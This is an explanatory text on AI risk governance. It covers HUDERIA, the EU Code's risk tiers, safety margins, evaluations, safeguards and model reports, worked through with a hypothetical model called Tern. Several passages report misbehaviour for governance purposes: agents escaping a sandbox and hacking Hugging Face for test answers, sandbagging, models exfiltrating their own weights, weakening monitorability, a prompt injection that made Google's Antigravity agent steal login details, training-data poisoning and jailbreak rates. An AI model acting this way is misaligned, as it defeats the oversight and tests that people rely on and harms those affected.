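The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is for both public bodies and companies. It starts with the people a system may affect and examines a particular system in its setting.

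Suppose a city's housing office uses Tern in a chat service that answers tenants' questions about unpaid rent and eviction notices. HUDERIA has four elements, which the office could apply like this:

1. **Context analysis.** Staff describe the service, the people it may affect and any conditions that make harm more likely. These conditions may lie in the area of use, the way developers built the system, or the way the office runs it. Staff then map the possible effects on rights and decide how much further work is justified.
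2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The office consults tenants, especially those most at risk and those with the least influence over the service. Staff also consider how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. The tenants might explain that many of them write at night, when nobody is there to correct a wrong answer.
3. **Impact assessment.** Staff work out how each harm could happen and rate its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability.
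4. **Mitigation plan.** The office prefers to avoid a harm altogether. Otherwise it reduces the harm, restores people to their earlier position or, as a last resort, compensates them. It could bar the service from answering questions about legal deadlines, show a telephone number beside each answer, or reopen the case of a tenant who relied on a mistake.

The context analysis includes "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all, so the office has to ask whether its existing methods, such as a telephone line, would serve tenants better. The office may stop the assessment at this stage if the likely effects are trivial, or abandon the project if it is incompatible with human rights. If the project goes ahead, the office repeats the assessment as the service and its surroundings change.

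These ratings depend heavily on which effects the assessor can imagine. The Council of Europe gives a housing chatbot much like this one as its example of a system with short-term effects. But a tenant who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer could lose their home, and the consequences could last for years.

HUDERIA has no legal force, and organisations may use only the parts they want. The Council of Europe launched an academy and an online platform for it on 16 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). In April 2026, some practical material was still missing, including the detailed guides to consulting stakeholders and allocating responsibilities.

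### What each method finds and misses

The EU Code works better for finding harms that depend mainly on what a model can do. Tern's developer, unlike the housing office, can test whether the model would help a user make a toxin, even if the user is a stranger with a stolen account.

HUDERIA is better at finding harms that depend on who the affected people are and what is at stake for them. If the chat service gives 40 tenants the wrong deadline, the consequences may be terrible for them but too small to count as systemic. Assessors following HUDERIA consider grave effects on a few people as well as milder effects on many. The Code covers discrimination and privacy, and it suggests community consultations as a source of information. But a signatory can drop a rights problem from its list if it decides the problem is not specific to advanced models.

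Both methods could miss some harms. Suppose 300 cities use Tern in this way, and each has a few wrongful evictions that look like ordinary mistakes. HUDERIA includes questions about the combined effects of similar systems, but no single city has the figures to answer them. Tern's developer might see the pattern in its usage data, but it may have stopped looking after deciding that the harm was not systemic. Finding the pattern would require the cities to report the errors to the developer, and the developer to treat many small failures as possible evidence of systemic harm.

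### Risks that nobody has listed

Any list of risks reflects what people have already seen or imagined. To find other risks, the Code requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore a model's behaviour and look for surprises. It also says its list of risk sources is incomplete.

The order of the steps weakens this requirement. Open-ended testing is part of risk analysis, which a signatory does separately for each risk it has already identified. While exploring Tern's hacking skills, a tester may happen to notice that it flatters users into bad financial decisions. But the Code does not clearly require anyone to explore the model without a listed risk in mind. A careful company would do some of this exploration before settling its list of risks.

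The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to use what it learns about the model when it compiles the list. A surprising result in a light test can also lead to a full assessment. But testers tend to look for variations on problems they know, and no search can show that a list is complete. Companies can limit the damage from surprises by giving a new model to a small group first and widening access as they learn more. HUDERIA's consultations may also turn up unexpected harms, because tenants know things about their lives that a developer would not think to ask about. This works only where an organisation chooses to consult them.

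### Agents and their surroundings

An AI agent is a system that takes actions to pursue a goal with limited human supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to agents because it regulates models and systems as if they were separate products with fairly stable risks. An agent's risks depend on where it works, which tools it can use and what its operator permits it to do.

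Anthropic has tested its model Claude by having it run a small office vending machine. In the first experiment, in 2025, Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the business did much better in the company's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Newer models may avoid these mistakes, but the experiment shows that a system's good results in one office may reveal little about how it will perform in another.

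Agents can also cause harm together when none of them seems dangerous alone. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of much simpler systems, which found that adaptive pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise profit margins. Testing one station's algorithm by itself would not have revealed the collusion.

Responsibility is also divided among companies. Suppose a travel firm builds a booking agent on Tern and connects it to an email service and a search tool from two other companies. A criminal hides instructions on a hotel's web page, and the agent follows them and sends out customers' passport details. Gardhouse and colleagues report a similar attack, in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code. Tern's developer did not choose the travel firm's tools, and the travel firm cannot inspect the model. The toolmakers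 often fall outside the Act's main categories, so their role in managing the risk depends largely on contracts.

The Code addresses some of this criticism. Signatories must consider the software that they can reasonably foresee a model becoming part of. The Code's list of risk sources includes access to tools, collusion with other AI systems and failures of coordination between them. Testers must also give the model the kind of tools it is expected to have in use. Gardhouse and colleagues call the Code's approach to agents' performance "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive". They add that some protections work best in the model itself. For example, one developer can stop a model from revealing private training data more reliably than every firm that builds an agent could.

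A developer can identify only the risks it can foresee. Tern's developer could expect someone to build a booking agent and could test whether the agent would follow hidden instructions, but it could not test every combination of tools or predict how thousands of agents will behave when they interact. The organisations that deploy agents control many of these conditions, but even for systems the Act classes as high-risk, their main performance duties are to keep logs and monitor the system.

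HUDERIA would help here because it examines the tools, permissions and human supervision in a particular setting. But an organisation using it still sees mainly its own agent. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest making more use of contract, tort and financial law, which already govern many of the settings where agents work. They also propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that organisations already collect under the Act. Pooling would be especially useful for detecting collusion and repeated small failures, which may be visible only in records from many deployments. But someone would have to analyse those records, and the AI Office had only about 125 staff across six units in late 2025.

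## Estimating risks and deciding whether they are acceptable

After listing a model's risks, a company has to decide how much of each risk it will accept. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to set their limits in advance and publish them. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to describe the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" without further safeguards, and the steps it would take to stay below them. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

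How much this promise restrains a company depends on the threshold, which the company writes itself. It could choose a risk threshold, which limits harm, such as a rule that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-euro cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Or it could choose a capability threshold, which limits what the model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. A risk threshold is closer to what people care about, but no test measures the risk directly. Staff can test for a capability, but they must then argue separately how much harm it would lead to.

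Under Commitment 3 of the EU Code, a signatory estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Under Commitment 4, it compares the model with tiers based mainly on capability and decides whether to go ahead.

### Collecting evidence

Tern, the hypothetical language model from the previous section, reaches its full assessment in July. In one of its developer's scenarios, five criminals use Tern to lock the files of 200 hospitals in a week.

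Staff first set a baseline using information that does not depend on Tern, such as records of past attacks on hospitals and the abilities of rival models. If criminals can already buy attack software of the same quality, Tern adds less to the risk than staff might assume from its test scores.

Staff then run model evaluations. The simplest are benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful results out of the model. In a human uplift study, researchers give the same task to people with and without access to the model and compare how well they do.

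Samwald and colleagues set three standards for these evaluations in the Code:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The sample should be large enough, for instance, and the answers should not have been in the training data.
- **External validity** means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility** means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

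Testers also have to work hard to bring out what the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A model that looks harmless with one attempt and no tools may look dangerous with hacking software and a hundred attempts. Testers need methods to reduce the risk of the model sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat the tests, and enough time. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If the company's case for release depends on particular safeguards, testers must attack those too.

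### Independent evaluators

The company's own staff may miss things or want the release to go ahead, so the Code requires evaluations by qualified outsiders as well as internal ones. The outsiders must know the risk area, have experience of testing models, and protect confidential information. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control when they reach their conclusions. The company must give them adequate access and time, and must not store or analyse their prompts or the model's replies without their permission.

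The company can skip outside evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk. The second is when the company cannot find a suitable evaluator, provided it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

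The second exception is hard to avoid while qualified evaluators are scarce, especially in areas such as weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But a company could make its search for evaluators fail by offering poor terms or a tight schedule, so the AI Office would need to check how the company searched as well as whether it did. Most experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) agreed that third-party audits before deployment would be effective, with the share ranging from 62% to 87% depending on the risk.

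### Estimating probability and severity

Test results show what Tern can do. To estimate how much harm could follow, the company needs a risk model, which describes how Tern's abilities could lead to that harm. Company staff might break the hospital scenario into four steps and ask security experts to estimate the probability of each. The figures here are invented.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
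|---|---|
| A gang gets access to Tern and sets out to attack hospitals this year | 40% |
| Tern finds a usable flaw in the hospitals' software | 25% |
| The attack program works on real hospital systems | 20% |
| The gang reaches 200 hospitals before anyone stops it | 10% |

Multiplying the four figures gives a yearly probability of 0.2%. But the true probability is 3.2% if each of the experts' figures is half what it should be, and about 0.01% if each is twice what it should be. Modest disagreements about each step can therefore lead to very different overall estimates.

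For this reason, a range is more honest than a single number. Suppose the company settles on a 0.1–1% yearly chance of an attack that causes €1–10 billion in damage. The expected loss, meaning the average loss per year over a very long period, then lies between these two values:

- lowest: 0.1% × €1 billion = €1 million
- highest: 1% × €10 billion = €100 million

The top of the range is 100 times the bottom. If the company had decided to accept an expected loss of up to €20 million a year, it could not tell from this estimate whether Tern was within that limit.

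The Code accepts numerical ranges like these, but a company can also use a grid with categories such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single label such as "moderate". In the AI Frontiers commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI calls the duty to estimate risk a major advance, because companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. The advance is smaller if a company labels a risk "moderate" without explaining how much harm that means.

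Some risks may be impossible to estimate with any confidence. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) note that people may know that AI systems can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how much more frequent or severe cyberattacks will become across an economy. They recommend that governments also make society more resilient, so that less depends on the forecast. In the hospital example, this could mean keeping offline copies of patient records, which would help whether the yearly probability was 0.1% or 3%.

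### Tiers fixed in advance

Under Commitment 4, the company must define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, although they can also reflect its tendencies or risk estimates. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers, so that the company always has a plan for a more dangerous model. The company's framework describes in broad terms the safeguards needed at each tier. It also estimates when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached.

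METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that companies can adapt to the Code. METR does not present it as an ideal framework, and notes that its descriptions do not always explain how to measure a tier.

| Risk | Example of a tier |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model solves, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours |
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model gives non-experts guidance that makes them significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon able to kill more than 100 people |
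| Loss of control, through automated AI research | The model completes, half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or makes researchers more than twice as fast |
| Harmful manipulation | Blank, for the company to fill in |

The blank entry points to a difficulty with the Code, which requires each company to set a measurable tier for manipulation. For most risks, a company can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that every signatory must examine, which include manipulation. METR's template offers no example of a manipulation tier to copy.

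Setting tiers in advance makes it harder for a company to adjust its risk tolerance just before a release. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that it prevents this, but the Code also lets companies update their frameworks. A company whose model reached an inconvenient tier could rewrite the tier, as long as it justified the new version and recorded how and why it had changed. The AI Office would receive the full text within five business days of the company's final approval. The rule would then have an effect only if the AI Office read the change and objected to a poor justification.

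### The safety margin

When a company compares the test score with the tier, it must add a safety margin to allow for errors and later changes. The Code lists three kinds: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out its full ability, and attackers may find a way around the safeguards.

In an invented example, a model called Tern scores 40% on a set of hacking tasks, and the company has set a tier at 60%. Staff think more skilled testers might have raised the score by another 15 points. They add 10 points for improvements they expect from new tools over the next few months.

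40 + 15 + 10 = 65

The total is above 60, so the company treats the tier as reached even though the measured score was well below it.

The Code does not specify how to calculate a margin, and the method can change the decision. If the company treated the two allowances as independent errors, unlikely both to be at their largest, it could combine them as √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points. The total would then be 58%, just below the tier. Simple addition is better here because staff expect the 10-point improvement, whereas the square-root method is for random errors that may cancel out. The company might need an even larger margin if the test has few tasks. With only 40 tasks, chance alone could move a score of 40% by about 15 points in either direction.

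### The decision to proceed

A company can still release a model that reaches a tier if it has the safeguards it listed for that tier and judges the remaining risk acceptable. METR's template, for example, would allow a company to release a model at the cyber tier if the company checked the identity of customers who wanted the advanced hacking abilities, monitored for misuse and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The company would also need strong protection against theft before it developed the model.

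If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before it proceeds. It may have to delay or restrict the release, or withdraw a model already on the market. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so an unacceptable risk found during training could force the company to stop.

The company must also decide whether the risks are acceptable when combined. Suppose it accepts a 0.5% yearly chance of disaster from each of the Code's four specified risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 2% a year. The Code requires a method for judging the overall risk but does not prescribe one. METR lists several options, including a limit on the total risk and a set of severe outcomes that the company must avoid.

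### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

The Code leaves companies to argue that their tiers and safeguards keep risk acceptable. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a more exact method based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and severity of harm per year. It then chooses two kinds of measurement:

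- A *key risk indicator* stands in for the level of danger. It is usually a test of what the model can do.
- A *key control indicator* shows how well the safeguards work, such as how often attackers get past them.

Each limit on the risk indicator has a matching target for the safeguard indicator. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must have a set level of protection against theft to keep the chance of about $500 million in damage below 1% a year. If the company cannot reach the safeguard target, it must pause development.

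Once a company has fixed any two of the tolerance, the capability limit and the safeguard target, the third follows. A simplified calculation for Tern shows why. Let *R* be the yearly probability of a disaster without safeguards, *T* the tolerance and *e* the share of attacks that the safeguards stop. If stopping a share of the attacks reduces the risk by the same share, the company needs

*R* × (1 − *e*) ≤ *T*, or *e* ≥ 1 − *T*/*R*

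With a tolerance of 0.5% a year, the safeguards would have to work this well:

| Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attacks the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 75% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 20% | 97.5% |

As the model becomes more dangerous, the company can tolerate fewer failures. The calculation also underestimates the risk from persistent attackers. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a criminal who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A useful control indicator would measure how often determined attackers succeed rather than how often single requests do.

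Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so a company may have to limit a model's capabilities to stay within its risk tolerance. They acknowledge that reliable numerical links between test scores and harm do not yet exist. A company could estimate such a link by asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of success rose by, say, ten percentage points. The test score would then indicate a level of real-world risk, but the estimate would still depend on the experts' judgement.

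The main advantage over the Code is that other people can check the reasoning. If Tern's developer publishes its risk tolerance and risk model along with the capability tier and list of safeguards, a critic can identify any step with an unrealistic probability instead of just saying that the safeguards seem weak.

### Models that anyone can download

Many safeguards work only while the developer runs the model, such as filtering requests and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. A developer loses these controls when it publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. In the calculation for Tern, *e* could then fall close to zero, and the company would have to be willing to accept the full risk that the model poses without safeguards.

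Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, address this problem. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. It has four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what rules people will use the model. For an open-weight model, this could be almost anywhere.
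- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. People range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to teams with resources like those of a developer. A skilled team can also strip out the safeguards and share the result with everyone else.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it by retraining it.
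- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm. Companies that screen orders for dangerous DNA, for example, make biological misuse harder.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging the dimensions together instead of testing each one separately. A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. The result puts the model in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or gradual release) or a red zone (no release until a new assessment). An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than one the developer keeps under its control.

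Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is their example of a gradual release. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the parameters only after finishing the safety evaluations. A gradual release gives a developer several chances to stop before it publishes the parameters, which it cannot undo.

Including resilience makes sense, because the same hacking tool does less damage where hospitals have good backups. But a downloadable model reaches every country at once, so a developer that judged resilience by conditions in Beijing or San Francisco could release a model that hospitals in poorer countries could not cope with. An overall judgement is also harder for outsiders to check than the paired indicators of Campos and colleagues, and a developer that wants to release its model could give resilience too much credit. As a precaution, developers could base their judgement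 on the resilience of the most vulnerable places the model is likely to reach, at least for irreversible harms.

### What the tests can show

All these methods depend on tests, and biology offers an unusually direct check on how well tests predict harm. Language models have outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

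Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

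The models may still have helped a little. The group that used them had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. In a later analysis of the pooled data, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a chance of success about a quarter lower to one more than twice as high. Participants' records suggest why high benchmark scores did not lead to better results. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials, and people in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

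In its template, METR presumes that a model has reached the biological tier if it scores about as well on benchmarks as certain models whose developers had already taken precautions. Evidence such as a laboratory study could overturn that presumption. A developer might cite this trial to show that models of mid-2025 gave beginners no large advantage. The trial would be weak evidence for a newer model, because developers have since released much more capable ones. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could also have missed a real effect on those tasks. And it included only beginners, so it does not show how much a model would help a trained biologist.

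Laboratory results can also arrive too late to inform a release decision. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Few developers would delay a release that long, so they will usually have to base their decisions on benchmarks and shorter studies. They could still run occasional laboratory trials to check whether the benchmarks are a good guide, and adjust their tiers accordingly.

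Benchmarks overstated the practical danger in this trial. Tests can also understate danger if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better. Régis and colleagues mention recent incidents in which AI agents from several leading companies escaped their testing environments. Testing may therefore create risk, which is a good reason to assess a model's ability to break out before giving it difficult tasks and powerful tools.

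Safeguards also need fresh testing. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop the monitored system before it does harm. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

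A small decline in a monitor's effectiveness could greatly increase the remaining risk. Suppose Tern's monitor stops 90% of dangerous actions, which reduces a 5% yearly risk to 0.5%. If a later version of Tern is harder to monitor and only 80% are stopped, the remaining risk doubles to 1%, even if the model has gained no new dangerous abilities. A developer that only repeated its capability tests would not notice the increase. The Code's safety margin has to allow for safeguards becoming less effective, and the AISI findings suggest that developers should allow more for agents and retest the monitors with each new version.

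### Who should set the tolerance?

Both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should decide this through a democratic process. They give the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aircraft makers choose only how to meet that limit.

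One argument for this view is that a developer profits from a release while others bear much of the risk. The patients in the hospital scenario have no contract with Tern's developer and never agreed to its risk tolerance. CSET reports that almost no companies had defined acceptable risk thresholds in 2025, and warns that commercial interests could get in the way of caution. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* goes further than Campos and colleagues, proposing that academia and civil society join government in setting and overseeing thresholds.

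Risks also add up across companies. If each of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18% a year. Each company might consider its own risk reasonable. Only a government, or a group of governments, could set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the companies.

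The main argument for leaving the decision to companies is that so little is known about the risks. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident records, whereas an AI regulator would have to set a numerical limit without knowing how to measure whether a model met it. Developers know their models best and can revise a tier within weeks when a better test appears. Governments are slower, as the EU's delay in updating its compute threshold shows. A premature standard might also require companies to keep passing a poor test after researchers had found a better one. Papadatos favours limits set by regulators in the long run but accepts that they are still hard to define for all risks.

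Outside experts surveyed in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were also divided on how to set different thresholds, although they widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Governments have made little visible progress on a common standard. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues cite a preliminary report by a United Nations scientific panel that still describes such thresholds as urgently needed.

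The objections about missing knowledge apply mostly to capability tiers, which depend on particular tests and need frequent revision, and less to a limit on outcomes. A government does not need to understand benchmarks to decide what yearly chance of a major attack on hospitals its citizens should have to accept. Companies could then propose tiers and safeguards that would keep them within the limit, and regulators could check the reasoning. The first estimates would be rough, but companies already make the same judgement whenever they release a model, usually without stating it.

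Until regulators set limits, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their own risk tolerance and consult the public about it. As an example, they give a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Many people would consider that far too high. If a company published such a figure, hospitals, insurers and governments could challenge it before the model's release, which they cannot easily do when the company says only that it has found the risk acceptable.

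## Safeguards, internal responsibility and reports to regulators

A company that finds a risk unacceptable has to reduce it before going ahead. The EU Code distinguishes safety measures, which limit what a model does and who can use it, from security measures, which protect the model against theft and unauthorised release. It also covers how a company should divide responsibility among its managers and what it must report to the AI Office.

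### Safety measures

If the hypothetical model Tern reaches its developer's tier for cyber offence, the company needs safeguards before it can release the model. The Code gives examples of safeguards but leaves the choice to the company.

The company can start by removing dangerous material from the data before training. In a November 2025 update to their safety report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. For Tern, filtering would probably suit the biological risk better than the hacking risk. A model trained without material on attack software is likely to be worse at repairing security flaws, which many of Tern's customers want it to do. Training data sets are also so large that staff can never be sure they have removed everything dangerous.

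Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests. In adversarial training, they devise attacks that get harmful answers out of the model and then train it to resist them. But the model keeps its dangerous knowledge, so a new attack may still extract it. A separate program can filter each request and reply, blocking any that seem to contain, for example, working attack code. Developers can also give access in stages, starting with security firms whose identity they have checked.

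### How well safety measures withstand attack

The Code requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It mentions jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its refusals. It sets no numerical standard, so each company has to justify its own, taking into account how it will release the model.

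Attackers often get past the safeguards on AI models. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks. According to developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time, although the rate was falling. If the tries are independent, about 7% of them succeed, so a developer could truthfully report that its model resists about 93% of attacks.

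Developers respond by combining several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. If refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But the layers may share a weakness. An attacker could ask Tern for an attack program in small, harmless-looking pieces that neither the model nor the filters recognise. If the second and third layers each stop only half of the attacks that reach them, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% get through, 25 times as many. A company that tests each layer separately would miss this shared weakness.

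Some developers have tried to remove harmful knowledge from trained open-weight models, a method called "unlearning", but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have reversed it by retraining on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the data before training seems harder to undo.

### Security measures and the attackers they must stop

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a company writes a Security Goal that names the attackers its measures are meant to protect against. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which the Code defines as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These professionals start with substantial equipment for cyberattacks but no access to the company's systems.

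A precise description of the attackers makes the goal easier to test, because the company could hire a team with similar skills and budget to try to break in. But the description leaves out government intelligence services, which have far more time and money. A company must add any other attackers it expects, given what its current and future models can do. A developer whose model is very good at hacking should probably expect interest from governments.

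Insiders include spies, disgruntled employees and AI models that try to copy their own parameters out of the company. Samwald and colleagues list measures against both kinds of attacker. A company should keep a register of every device that stores the parameters, review at least every six months who can access them, and check training data for tampering. According to Bengio and colleagues, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must explain the choice to the AI Office.

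The list also includes sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what a model can reach, but these can fail. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a sandbox in July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test.

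OpenAI had switched off the filters that its public products use to block high-risk hacking. Testers have good reason to do this, and the Code calls for testing the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. But during such a test, the sandbox may be the main protection for everyone outside the company, so it needs to be stronger than in ordinary use.

### Four responsibilities

Commitment 8 of the Code divides the work of managing systemic risk into four responsibilities. Tern's developer, which earns too much to qualify for the concessions for smaller firms, could assign them like this:

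- **Risk committee of the supervisory board:** *oversight*. Its members check that the company's risk process works.
  - **Head of internal audit,** who reports to the committee: *assurance*. Audit staff, with outside help where appropriate, examine whether the process is adequate.
- **Chief executive**
  - **Head of research and head of product:** *ownership*. They manage the risks that their own work creates, pass parts of the task to managers below them, and handle the response to serious incidents.
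  - **Chief risk officer:** *support and monitoring*. This executive's staff carry out risk assessments and watch how the other departments manage risk.

The chief risk officer must not also run research or product. Suppose the test results arrive in August, and Tern reaches the cyber tier only if staff include a generous safety margin. The head of product has promised customers a September launch and will get a bonus if it happens. If they also ran monitoring, they would have to decide whether their own launch should wait. Without lying, they could get the answer they wanted by choosing a slightly smaller margin and giving a plausible reason for it. A separate risk officer has no launch to protect and can challenge that choice.

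The Code presumes that a company with this arrangement has met the requirement. A company can organise itself differently, but it then loses the presumption and may have to show that its structure works. For smaller firms, the Code calls for at least one executive to do the monitoring and does not repeat the ban on combining the roles. This concession is hard to justify, because combining the roles creates the same conflict of interest in a small company.

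Even when the roles are separate, the head of product and the chief risk officer both answer to the chief executive, who may want the launch as much as the head of product does, and the Code does not give the risk officer a veto. The head of internal audit can go directly to the risk committee, but this helps only if the committee is willing to hear bad news. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, found that even the fuller frameworks leading companies had recently published sometimes did not clearly assign authority to make decisions.

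The people responsible also need staff, money, information and computing power. If the chief risk officer had to ask the head of research for chips before each test, the tests might never get done. The Code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of one include staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and companies not retaliating against employees who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

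Signatories seem to have found the division of responsibilities hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarifying and provides a detailed checklist.

### The Model Report

The Model Report gives the AI Office the company's case for releasing a particular model. It contains:

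- a description of the model, how the company developed it, how people use it and how it should behave;
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of all relevant tests, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
- the safety and security measures, with the limitations of the safety measures;
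- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers;
- plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- discoveries that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as a much more efficient way to train models.

Tern's developer might write that its reasoning would no longer hold if attackers found a method that got past the safeguards in more than 5% of attempts. If someone later published such a method, the company would have to update the report and could not easily argue that the discovery made no difference.

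The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help the AI Office understand what the test involved, but they are too few to reveal rare behaviour. If Tern does something dangerous in 1% of its attempts, the chance that five samples include one of those attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples, and should whenever a company's safety argument depends on a behaviour being rare.

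The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may remove only what national security law requires it to withhold. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval, so it can release the model before anyone at the AI Office has read the report.

The company can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, but it must then provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and any discoveries that affect wider risks, but not the test results or the full account of the safeguards. Tern could therefore be on sale for three weeks while the AI Office had the company's argument without most of the evidence. The delay matters more for an open-weight model, because the company could not recall the copies if the evidence turned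 out to be weak.

For its most capable models, a company normally updates the report at least every six months and gives the AI Office each update within five business days of its final approval. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act's rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

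The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The Code sets a deadline in days for the initial report.

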